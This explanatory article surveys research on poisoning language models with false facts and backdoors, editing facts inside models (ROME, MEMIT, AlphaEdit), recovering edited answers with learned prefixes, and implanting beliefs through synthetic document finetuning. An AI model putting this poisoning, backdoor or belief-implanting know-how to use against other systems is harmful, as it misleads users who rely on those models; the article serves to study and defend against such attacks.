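Developers sometimes update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested what happens when that text repeats falsehoods. The researchers paired each of 52 well-known facts with a plausible false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. They wrote both versions in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news reports and forum posts, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion weights only on these texts.

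The experiment varied how much of the text about the same 52 facts was false. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. At 90% or more, the rate passed 55% and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version, so true answers were probably somewhat more common than false ones when the text was evenly split.

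Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that "moderate poisoning (50–100%)" changed over 55% of responses, but their detailed results show this only for 90% and above. In the abstract of an earlier workshop version of *Layer of Truth*, the changes are said to occur with "minimal poisoned exposure". "Minimal" can only refer to the amount of text, since a small share of false text had little effect. When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with about 100,000 tokens, though the batch size would allow up to a million. Even a million tokens would be at most 20,000 per fact, far below the millions that Slocum and colleagues needed for one claim.

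The training conditions probably explain much of that gap. Churina and colleagues trained small models only on short passages about the same few facts. This also damaged the models more generally. They did much worse on a test of common sense, and late in training they produced repetitive text and fragments when asked to justify a false answer. A real update would contain far more varied text, and false statements would rarely make up close to 90% of its text about any well-known fact.

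Two findings make it less clear that true text learned earlier protects a model. The models' answers changed more on concrete, frequently mentioned facts than on specialized ones, although the models had presumably read more true text about the frequently mentioned facts. The test covered only 52 facts, so this difference could depend on which false alternatives the researchers chose. Models trained on the English falsehoods also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian, though they gave unclear answers more often than the planted ones.

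### What post-training leaves

Most people use a chatbot, not a base model, so a planted claim matters mainly if it survives post-training, which doesn't usually address it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with false comparisons as well as gibberish. They wrote conversations in which an assistant wrongly answered questions comparing 50 pairs of things, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. In conversations about another 50 pairs, the assistant favored one product over a competitor. The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is at least a million tokens per pair on average.

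The researchers then post-trained the models on good example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. On held-out questions, the models still leaned towards the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did. After post-training, the model with 7 billion weights generated a claim that Texas was slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both. Zhang and colleagues tested the false comparisons only at 0.1%, and their often-quoted figure of 0.001% applies to the gibberish backdoor.

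The researchers also planted a phrase meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after safety training they found no consistent sign of this effect. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse such requests, whereas nothing in the post-training data would have corrected the height of Mont Blanc. That may be why only the false height persisted, though Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models were too weak to learn the harmful behavior properly.

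Graf and colleagues, who had estimated how often readers' comments reach a training collection, found that much less survived later training. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text containing short question-and-answer passages favoring one company or its product over a rival's, such as Citroën over Renault. They then tuned the models on ordinary instructions and safety examples. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the planted choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in that score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

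| Weights in the model | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.1% planted | Share of the 0.1% effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

At the lowest dose, larger base models shifted more, perhaps because they were trained on more text, so the same share contained more planted tokens. The 709-million-weight model was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens at 0.001%, and the 65-million-weight model on about 260,000 at 0.01%. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 11.1 and 9.5 points, although the planted share differed by a factor of ten. So the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share for a brand preference too. Little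 of the other text would have compared the two companies directly, so this doesn't show that the same holds for a well-documented fact.

Adding more of the same text eventually had little effect. For the largest model, a hundred times as much planted text raised the shift only from 11.2 to 19.0 points. Each model was trained on just 40 different planted passages of about 50 tokens, so at the highest dose each passage must have appeared roughly 26,000 times. Once a model has learned a passage, more copies probably add little. After instruction tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at every dose.

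Instruction tuning removed even more of the effect when the planted text looked like an ordinary comment, without the question and answer labels used in some other versions. The unlabelled text shifted the two largest base models' scores by 17 to 18 points, but after tuning the scores were within 0.3 points of the clean models'.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that instruction tuning erased the preference. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as the planted text, but tested each tuned model in a chat format. Part of the drop may come from this change of format, in which case the preference could still be in the weights and reappear with another kind of prompt. Each pair of companies also had only 20 test questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.

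Zhang and colleagues found lasting effects in models of up to 7 billion weights, while Graf and colleagues found that the effect faded as models grew, and it is hard to say why. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their planted text as chats, which may have helped it carry over to a chatbot, but the effect of Graf and colleagues' chat-style version faded too. The post-training data also differed, and Graf and colleagues used only example answers, without the stage that compares better and worse ones. Neither team worked with a model close to the size of today's commercial ones. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not fix Alber and colleagues' medical models, which is some evidence that the effects can last.

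After planting the language-switch backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, even though all the versions had worked almost perfectly at first. Unrelated training can apparently wear down a planted behavior without contradicting it, but a developer can't count on any particular amount of weakening. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

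### An attack and a stray joke

Even the smallest number of documents that worked in these experiments is far more than a typical joke supplies. A satirical article may appear on its original site and a few others. Even if a pipeline like Dolma 3's scores the page highly and repeats it, the joke appears perhaps ten times in the training data. The gibberish backdoor took 250 documents, and most false claims took thousands.

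An attacker also makes every document support the same claim, while independent jokes, like the scattered misprints, rarely repeat the same false claim. A joke that people repost word for word is more like an attack, but if it becomes famous, many of the new pages about it will explain that it was a joke.

The amount of false text it takes probably depends most on how much other text competes with it. A joke about pizza competes with thousands of real recipes, whereas "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a model can learn an error from only a few pages. The old passages that Snoswell and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked much like a trigger phrase, because the training data would have contained almost no text that continued them differently.

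A joke needs far fewer copies to influence an answer when the model reads it while answering. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search for documents and write reports. Without planted documents, none of the six configurations reached the false conclusions the researchers tested for. One misleading document raised the average rate to 54.7%, and five raised it only to 58.3%. Most stray jokes therefore probably reach users through a search. If a false claim is in a model's weights, it probably came from many pages, and deleting the best-known one from the training data would leave the others.

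## Rewriting a single fact inside the model

The smallest possible repair to a model that has learned a false claim would be to change only the weights that produce it. Researchers call this knowledge editing, and it aims to change what a model says about one fact while leaving the rest as it was. Most of the methods below use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds where the model recalls the fact and rewrites the weights there.

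### Where a model recalls a fact

Locate-then-edit methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is "is in the city of" and the object is Seattle. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object. To correct a model that learned a misprint about the bridge, an editor would keep "the bridge opened in" and replace 1913 with 1931.

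*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls the object of a fact. Its technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same sentence. In the first run, the model reads the sentence normally and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually stops it from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but reset the model's internal state at one token and one layer to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information needed for the prediction.

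Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention, the component that moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about the subject at the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

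A feed-forward layer contains two large matrices of weights. The first turns the model's current state into a list of numbers called a key. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into another list, called a value, which the layer adds to the state:

$$v = Wk$$

On this view, the key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the model has stored about it. All the keys share the matrix $W$, so an editor has to change $W$ to give one key a new value while changing the other keys' values as little as possible.

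### One fact at a time: ROME

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first computes the key for the subject, $k_*$. To do this, it runs the model on 50 short random passages that each end with the subject's name, and averages the keys at the last token of the name.

Next, ROME searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model predict the new object. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after an edit places it in Paris.

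Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently gives. $C$ is a matrix that records which directions are most common among the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row of numbers.

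Editing one fact can also change others, as an example with two-number keys shows. Suppose the subject being corrected has the key (0.6, 0.8) and an unrelated subject has the key (1, 0). If $C$ is ignored, the unrelated subject's value shifts by 60% of the correction, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. Now suppose the keys in the Wikipedia sample lie mostly along the first direction, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. ROME then makes most of its change in the second direction, and the unrelated value shifts by only about 10% of the correction.

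Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the test. After a single edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one practically every time, and 96.4% of the time when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement lowered that figure to 40.4%.

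The edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had located the facts, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of the tracing results. But these results are averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor has found where the model stores the fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applied ROME to moral judgements, used the default layer in its editing software without tracing.

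### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It puts the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix $K_1$, and the gaps between their wanted and current values in a matrix $R$. The change to the weights is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

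$C_0$ does the same job as $C$ in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the layer to give exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT computes the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones.

MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, so each layer needs only a small change. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 closes one-sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

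MEMIT still accepts some damage to old facts in return for storing new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid that trade. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that those keys hardly use, known as the null space. A projection matrix $P$ then removes every part of an edit that lies outside those directions, so that

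$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The protected keys give the same values before and after the edit. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection, and $I$ for the identity matrix, the full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

In the two-number example, AlphaEdit would make the whole change in the second direction and leave the unrelated value unchanged. Because it uses only one direction, the change there has to be larger to have the same effect (1.25 times the gap, ignoring the term that keeps the update small). The more a subject's key overlaps with the protected keys, the larger the change has to be, and if it overlaps completely, no edit is possible.

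The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the equation. Real keys leave almost no direction unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 in $K_0K_0^{\top}$). The projection also protects only what the 100,000 sampled facts represent. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, the model preferred the new object 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score on facts about similar subjects, which the edits should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

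### Trying an edit on the glue advice

Suppose a model had learned in training, not from a retrieved page, to recommend glue for keeping cheese on pizza. Editing that advice inside the model would require expressing it as a subject, a relation and an object, and there is no good way to do that.

One attempt would make "pizza" the subject, "keeps its cheese on with the help of" the relation and "glue" the object. The editor then needs a replacement for "glue", because the methods above can overwrite an answer but not delete it. A cook might suggest less sauce, drier cheese or letting the pizza cool, but none of these is the one right answer in the way Seattle is.

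This edit could also affect other questions about pizza. The model computes the key when it reaches the word "pizza", before it reads the rest of the sentence, so the new value enters every sentence about pizza. ROME's search for the value explicitly protects only sentences of the form "pizza is a". CounterFact's check for side effects would not detect damage to other pizza facts, because it tests only similar subjects.

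Another attempt would follow *CounterMoral*, which took its key from the last token of a phrase describing an action. With "adding glue to pizza sauce" as the phrase and "unsafe" as the new object, the edit might correct the answer to a user who asks whether adding glue is safe. But a user who asks how to stop cheese sliding off pizza doesn't mention glue. The edit would take effect only after the model had written the phrase itself, and by then it would already have given the advice.

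Bixonimania, the invented eye disease, fits the format better. The subject is "bixonimania", and the new object could be "invented disease". However, ROME is designed to preserve how the model continues "bixonimania is a", which is what needs to change, so an editor would have to weaken or remove that safeguard. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is harder, because the model produces the false phrase as an answer and the sentences that lead to it have no common subject. The bridge's opening year suits the method best of the errors discussed so far, because it has one subject, one relation, and a short, known right answer.

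### Four measures of an edit

Researchers score an edited model by asking it questions and counting the expected answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the edited model's answer to question $x_i$, $y_i$ is the expected answer, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Four measures use this formula, each with different questions. The examples assume that an editor has corrected the bridge's opening year from 1913 to 1931.

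| Measure | Example question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | When did the bridge open? (the wording used for the edit) | 1931 |
| Generalization | In what year did the bridge open to traffic? | 1931 |
| Locality | When did a different bridge open? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | How old was the bridge in 1950? | 19 |

Older papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity". They often compared only the probabilities of the old and new objects, as in the CounterFact results above. Other tests fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked its prediction of each next token. Both methods are more lenient than judging an answer the model writes itself.

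Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used the stricter method. They let edited models write freely, and a larger model judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one. The larger model's verdicts matched those of human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases. They applied edits one after another, since a developer will keep finding errors to correct.

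After all the edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, were applied in sequence to Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 69.49 for reliability, 55.50 for generalization, 8.38 for locality and 8.58 for portability. ROME fell to near zero on all four, as did MEND, which trains a separate network to turn a correction into a weight change. Every method that edited weights did worse than a simple retrieval system that stored the corrections as text and gave the model the relevant ones with each question.

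The locality score of 8.38 looks worse than it is. By the definition in the table, an unedited model should score 100, because its answers have not changed. But Ren and colleagues scored answers against a reference, and many of the unedited model's answers were already wrong. Their results for a version of the same Llama model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, include the unedited scores:

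| After sequential edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 |
| Retrieval | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 |

AlphaEdit roughly halved the locality score in this model. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) measures the side effects more cleanly by comparing each answer with the model's own earlier one. After sequential edits with AlphaEdit, the model kept 38% of the answers it should have kept on ZsRE and 53% on CounterFact. The side effects are real, but Ren and colleagues' figure exaggerates them.

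The scores after a single edit may matter more to somebody who wants to fix only one error. In the reasoning model, ROME's reliability score was 36 and AlphaEdit's was 43, far below the near-perfect results that earlier papers reported. Ren and colleagues read some of the failures closely and found that an edited model often began with the right token but then reasoned back to the old fact, or made up an explanation to connect the two. This is a serious weakness for current chatbots because many of them write out long reasoning before they answer.

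### What happens as edits accumulate

Damage from repeated editing is a long-standing problem with these methods. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes editing GPT-J up to 2,000 times, one fact at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model's answers about similar subjects got steadily worse. The model also lost earlier edits, although with MEMIT it lost a little over a third as many as with ROME.

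AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original experiments with the released code and got nearly the same results for how well the edits worked and how much they affected similar subjects. They then went up to 10,000 edits, testing the model after every thousand. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the limit of the original tests, and got worse after about 5,000. By then the model had also become worse at general language tasks and at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

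The method also worked less consistently on newer models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0% after editing. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the inconsistent results to assumptions about a model's internal layout that don't hold for some newer designs. Phi-3, for example, merges matrices that AlphaEdit's code handles separately.

Ren and colleagues tested how editing affected mathematical reasoning. After 10 edits with ROME, the reasoning model's average accuracy dropped by only 2.74 points, but after 100 edits it was close to zero. With AlphaEdit, accuracy hardly changed over 100 edits. A developer could therefore make a modest number of corrections with AlphaEdit without ruining a model's mathematical reasoning, though some of its other facts would still change.

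Claims that combine several facts are harder to edit. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to break descriptions of events into triples, then edited the triples one after another. Most weight-editing methods failed almost completely, and AlphaEdit did much worse than it did on single facts. The bixonimania papers make this kind of claim, combining a name, a cause, a symptom, a prevalence and a treatment trial.

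### Why a small edit might spread

Ren and colleagues attribute the side effects to how unevenly a model's internal states vary. They collected these states for many inputs and used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to split them into directions. The states vary a great deal from input to input along some directions and hardly at all along others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction with the most variation had a singular value of 4,922 and the one with the least had 0.0000385, a ratio of over 100 million. They call this unevenness dimensional collapse.

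They measure how much an edit disturbs direction $k$ by dividing the shift it causes by the usual size of the signal there:

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an edit shifts the model's internal state by 0.1 along each of two directions. If the usual signal is 100 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, the shift is a thousandth of the signal in the first and ten times the signal in the second. Later layers receive this distorted state, which may affect answers about other subjects. If successive edits push in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

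The measurements support parts of this account. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the shift was larger than the usual signal in nearly all of the 4,096 directions in each listed layer. With more ROME edits, $R_k$ rose and the scores for reliability, locality and portability fell. That correlation is weak evidence of causation, because increasing the number of edits would by itself produce both changes.

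Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this explanation. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B, the shift in layer 30 exceeded the usual signal in 1 direction with MEND and in 4,095 with AlphaEdit. Yet MEND soon destroys the model and AlphaEdit doesn't, so the number of disturbed directions does not predict which methods fail.

Ren and colleagues found a clearer difference between ROME and AlphaEdit when they measured how closely the ten strongest directions in layer 30 still lined up with the original ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. With ROME, alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and below 0.01 after 100. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after the whole sequence, although weaker directions had moved a long way. This suggests that a model collapses when edits disturb its strongest directions, regardless of what happens to the weaker ones.

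Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, and they say that a large $R_k$ signals a risk but does not by itself mean that the model will fail. The mathematics assumes that each edit is small and that the main directions stay fixed, which their data show is untrue after many edits. They also caution that their results do not rule out weight editing altogether, since it might still work under tight constraints or with better safeguards.

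### Ripple effects

Correcting a fact should also change some other answers. If bixonimania is an invented disease, then nothing treats it, nobody has it, and it doesn't belong on a list of conditions caused by blue light. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and portability measures whether they occur. AlphaEdit's portability score on Llama-3.1-8B was 8.58, which means the edited model rarely gave the answers that follow from the correction. Jung and colleagues found a similar gap on RIPE, a benchmark for ripple effects. AlphaEdit scored 98% on the question used for the edit, but only 48% on generality, which requires the new answer when the question changes.

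An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Fully correcting a model on bixonimania would take one edit for questions that name the disease and others for questions that mention only pink eyelids or blue light.

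When an edit also changes what the model says about related facts, it can create new errors. As a test, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It had made up details to fit the new fact, and it could do the same after a true correction.

AlphaEdit's edits may carry over poorly to related answers because the method preserves so much of what the model already knows. After a single edit to the reasoning model, AlphaEdit scored higher than ROME on locality, which measures whether unrelated answers stay the same (13.5 against 3.0), but lower on portability, which measures whether answers that depend on the edit change too (8.9 against 18.0). Slocum and colleagues, who taught models false claims with thousands of documents, likewise found that AlphaEdit did not implant claims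 deeply.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, that ROME and MEMIT hide the old fact without overwriting it. They searched for a small set of weights on which many different edits depended. In GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the weights in the layer ROME edited made the model prefer the original object again for 82% of edits not used in the search. For MEMIT, switching off 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer reversed 74%.

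According to Holmov and colleagues, an edit makes the layer produce an unusually strong signal, and later layers attend to it so heavily that the original fact no longer reaches the output. The probabilities fit this description. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, but gave the new answers 0.87 after editing with ROME. When the researchers switched off the same weights before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%. If the old fact is still present, a question that reaches it by another route could produce the old answer. That would explain the missing ripple effects, although these experiments don't test the link directly.

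### Bringing back the old answer

Holmov and colleagues had to change the model's weights to undo an edit, but Baser, Yeo and colleagues (November 2026) changed only the input in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. For each edited model, they used 1,000 edited facts to learn a single prefix, a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before the question. They then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. The prefix restored the pre-edit answer for an average of 80.07% of these held-out facts across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could paste into a chat window, restored 49.0%.

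The result shows that a model can pass the usual tests of an edit and still be able to produce the old answer. It doesn't mean that users would keep seeing that answer, since nobody would type such a prefix by accident. The possibility of recovering the old answer matters more for private information, which someone might deliberately seek, than for a joke about pizza.

For false claims the result is harder to interpret. Baser and colleagues used CounterFact, so most of the answers they recovered were true facts that the edits had replaced with false ones. On unedited models, the prefixes raised the share of factual questions answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they may work partly by making a model better at recalling true facts in general. If an edit had replaced a falsehood with the truth, the same prefix might strengthen the truth. A prefix trained to recover falsehoods might still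 succeed, but that would need its own experiment. Baser and colleagues also note that recovering an answer does not prove that the original knowledge remains intact in any particular part of the model.

Other people can also undo a developer's corrections in an open model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed chosen edits without the original weights or a full list of what had changed. They designed the method to remove malicious edits and keep useful ones, but it was not perfectly selective. In one test with ROME on GPT-2 XL, the model's answers on the edits meant to stay matched the edited model's answers 74% of the time.

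### Tests on real errors

Most of these experiments put falsehoods into models instead of removing them. CounterFact consists of false statements, and Ren and colleagues describe both of their single-fact datasets as counterfactual. Researchers use falsehoods because a small change can make an edit look successful if the model already gives the new answer a substantial probability. Meng and colleagues therefore chose false objects to which the model assigned a low probability.

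The MEMIT paper comes closest to testing repair. Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 real-world facts from their version of ZsRE into GPT-J. The model's accuracy on questions about these facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, and on paraphrased questions from 25.8% to 89.7%. Accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%, but the ROME paper warns that random facts are a poor check for damage, which is more likely to appear in closely related facts.

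Even this experiment doesn't show that editing can remove a learned falsehood. GPT-J may have got most of the questions wrong because it had never learned the answers. Adding a missing fact is different from replacing a misconception that appeared on thousands of pages in the training data.

Repairing a real error could be easier than these benchmarks suggest. A model trained on conflicting pages might have learned both the false answer and the true one, in which case an edit only has to make the true one more likely than the false one. The model may also already have learned facts that depend on the true answer, so fewer of them would need correcting. This doesn't apply in a data void, where the model has learned no true answer for an edit to strengthen.

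A direct test would start from false claims that a model makes, such as its wrong answers on TruthfulQA. Researchers would edit in the true answers, then reword the questions, ask about the consequences of the new answers, and keep questioning the model over several turns. They would also need to check for the old claim in long answers to questions that don't mention it, because most users would come across advice about glue that way.

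## Training the model further on corrected text

Knowledge editing requires a subject, relation and object, and the glue advice doesn't fit that form. A developer can instead have a language model write thousands of correct pages about keeping cheese on pizza, then train the model that needs correcting on them. This method is called synthetic document finetuning. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant false claims and compared it with knowledge editing and with stating the claim in the prompt. Only finetuning often made a claim behave like ordinary knowledge.

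### How synthetic document finetuning works

The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for example, the description should specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length. Otherwise the documents might contradict one another.

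A language model then lists types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It generates several ideas for each type, then writes and revises each document. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. The 20 million tokens for each claim cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5, the model they mostly used, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

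They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from the C4 collection to keep the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. For the same reason, they started each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which they left out of the loss. The model then learns to bring up the claim mainly after the marker, which users never type.

Finally, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already gone through post-training, to predict the next token of this mixture. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

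$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million weights. At rank 64, the setting Slocum and colleagues used, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they have about one million weights. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, so a developer who dislikes the result can remove them and get the original model back. The synthetic text is also much smaller than a pretraining corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 300,000 times as many tokens.

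The variety of the documents matters more than a test of direct questions would show. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the 40,000 documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions that required reasoning from the claim. A developer who trained a model on one correction in many wordings might therefore get the right answer to "How do I keep cheese on pizza?" from a model that still includes glue when it writes a recipe.

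To correct a model on bixonimania, the invented eye disease, the starting description could be the true story of the experiment. The documents might include retraction notices, encyclopedia entries and lecture notes on invented diseases. Documents about pizza could instead avoid mentioning glue and have cooks recommend less sauce or drier cheese. The pipeline in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* does the reverse, implanting falsehoods with documents that omit any allusion to the truth. Whether a correction works better when it names the error remains to be tested.

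### Belief depth

A model can repeat a claim when asked and ignore it the rest of the time. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge when the model reasons about related topics, when the claim is challenged, and in the model's internal states. They tested 24 false claims. Some were egregious, like the false law of gravity above. Others were technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were invented versions of news events from before or after the model's training cutoff.

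One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether this affected the model's reasoning on related tasks, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text written as if the claim were true, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

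For comparison, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the user's question) and kept the most persuasive one. With this prompt, the model used the false claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, which rewrites stored facts without training, did poorly on nearly everything. To use it, they had to break each description into single-sentence edits, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help.

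The finetuned models used the false claims in related tasks about as consistently as the prompted ones and usually maintained them when challenged. Some cited details from the documents to try to persuade the model challenging them. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely changed its position even with as many as 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

Egregious claims were the exception. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also found most egregious claims hard to implant.

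The internal tests used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. But they did the same when the claims were only in the prompt, and the model readily gave up those claims, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and trained probes to find any consistent difference between truth and falsehood. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a claim doesn't necessarily mean the model treats it as false, because the probe may be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their greater use of words that express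 surprise.

Implanted claims spread less reliably in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. The post describes models that recalled a claim when asked but didn't act on it in other tasks. Apollo trained on about 9,600 longer documents, with nearly the same total number of tokens as Slocum and colleagues used. To get the models to use the claims more, Apollo dropped the marker and sometimes also the web pages, both of which were meant to stop a claim from appearing where it doesn't belong.

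*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post, reports probe measurements on two smaller Llama models. After training on incorrect instructions for baking cakes, the 8-billion-weight model's probability for the false claim rose by 0.38, while its average probability for related claims fell by 0.02. The 3-billion-weight model changed its answers about related claims in the expected direction more often, but also changed its answers about unrelated subjects.

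### From implanting falsehoods to removing them

These experiments suggest that a developer could also replace a false claim with a true one, deeply enough to affect the model's reasoning, without retraining from scratch. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues trained their models to replace true claims with false ones. As with knowledge editing, training in a true claim may be easier, because it agrees with more of what the model has already learned.

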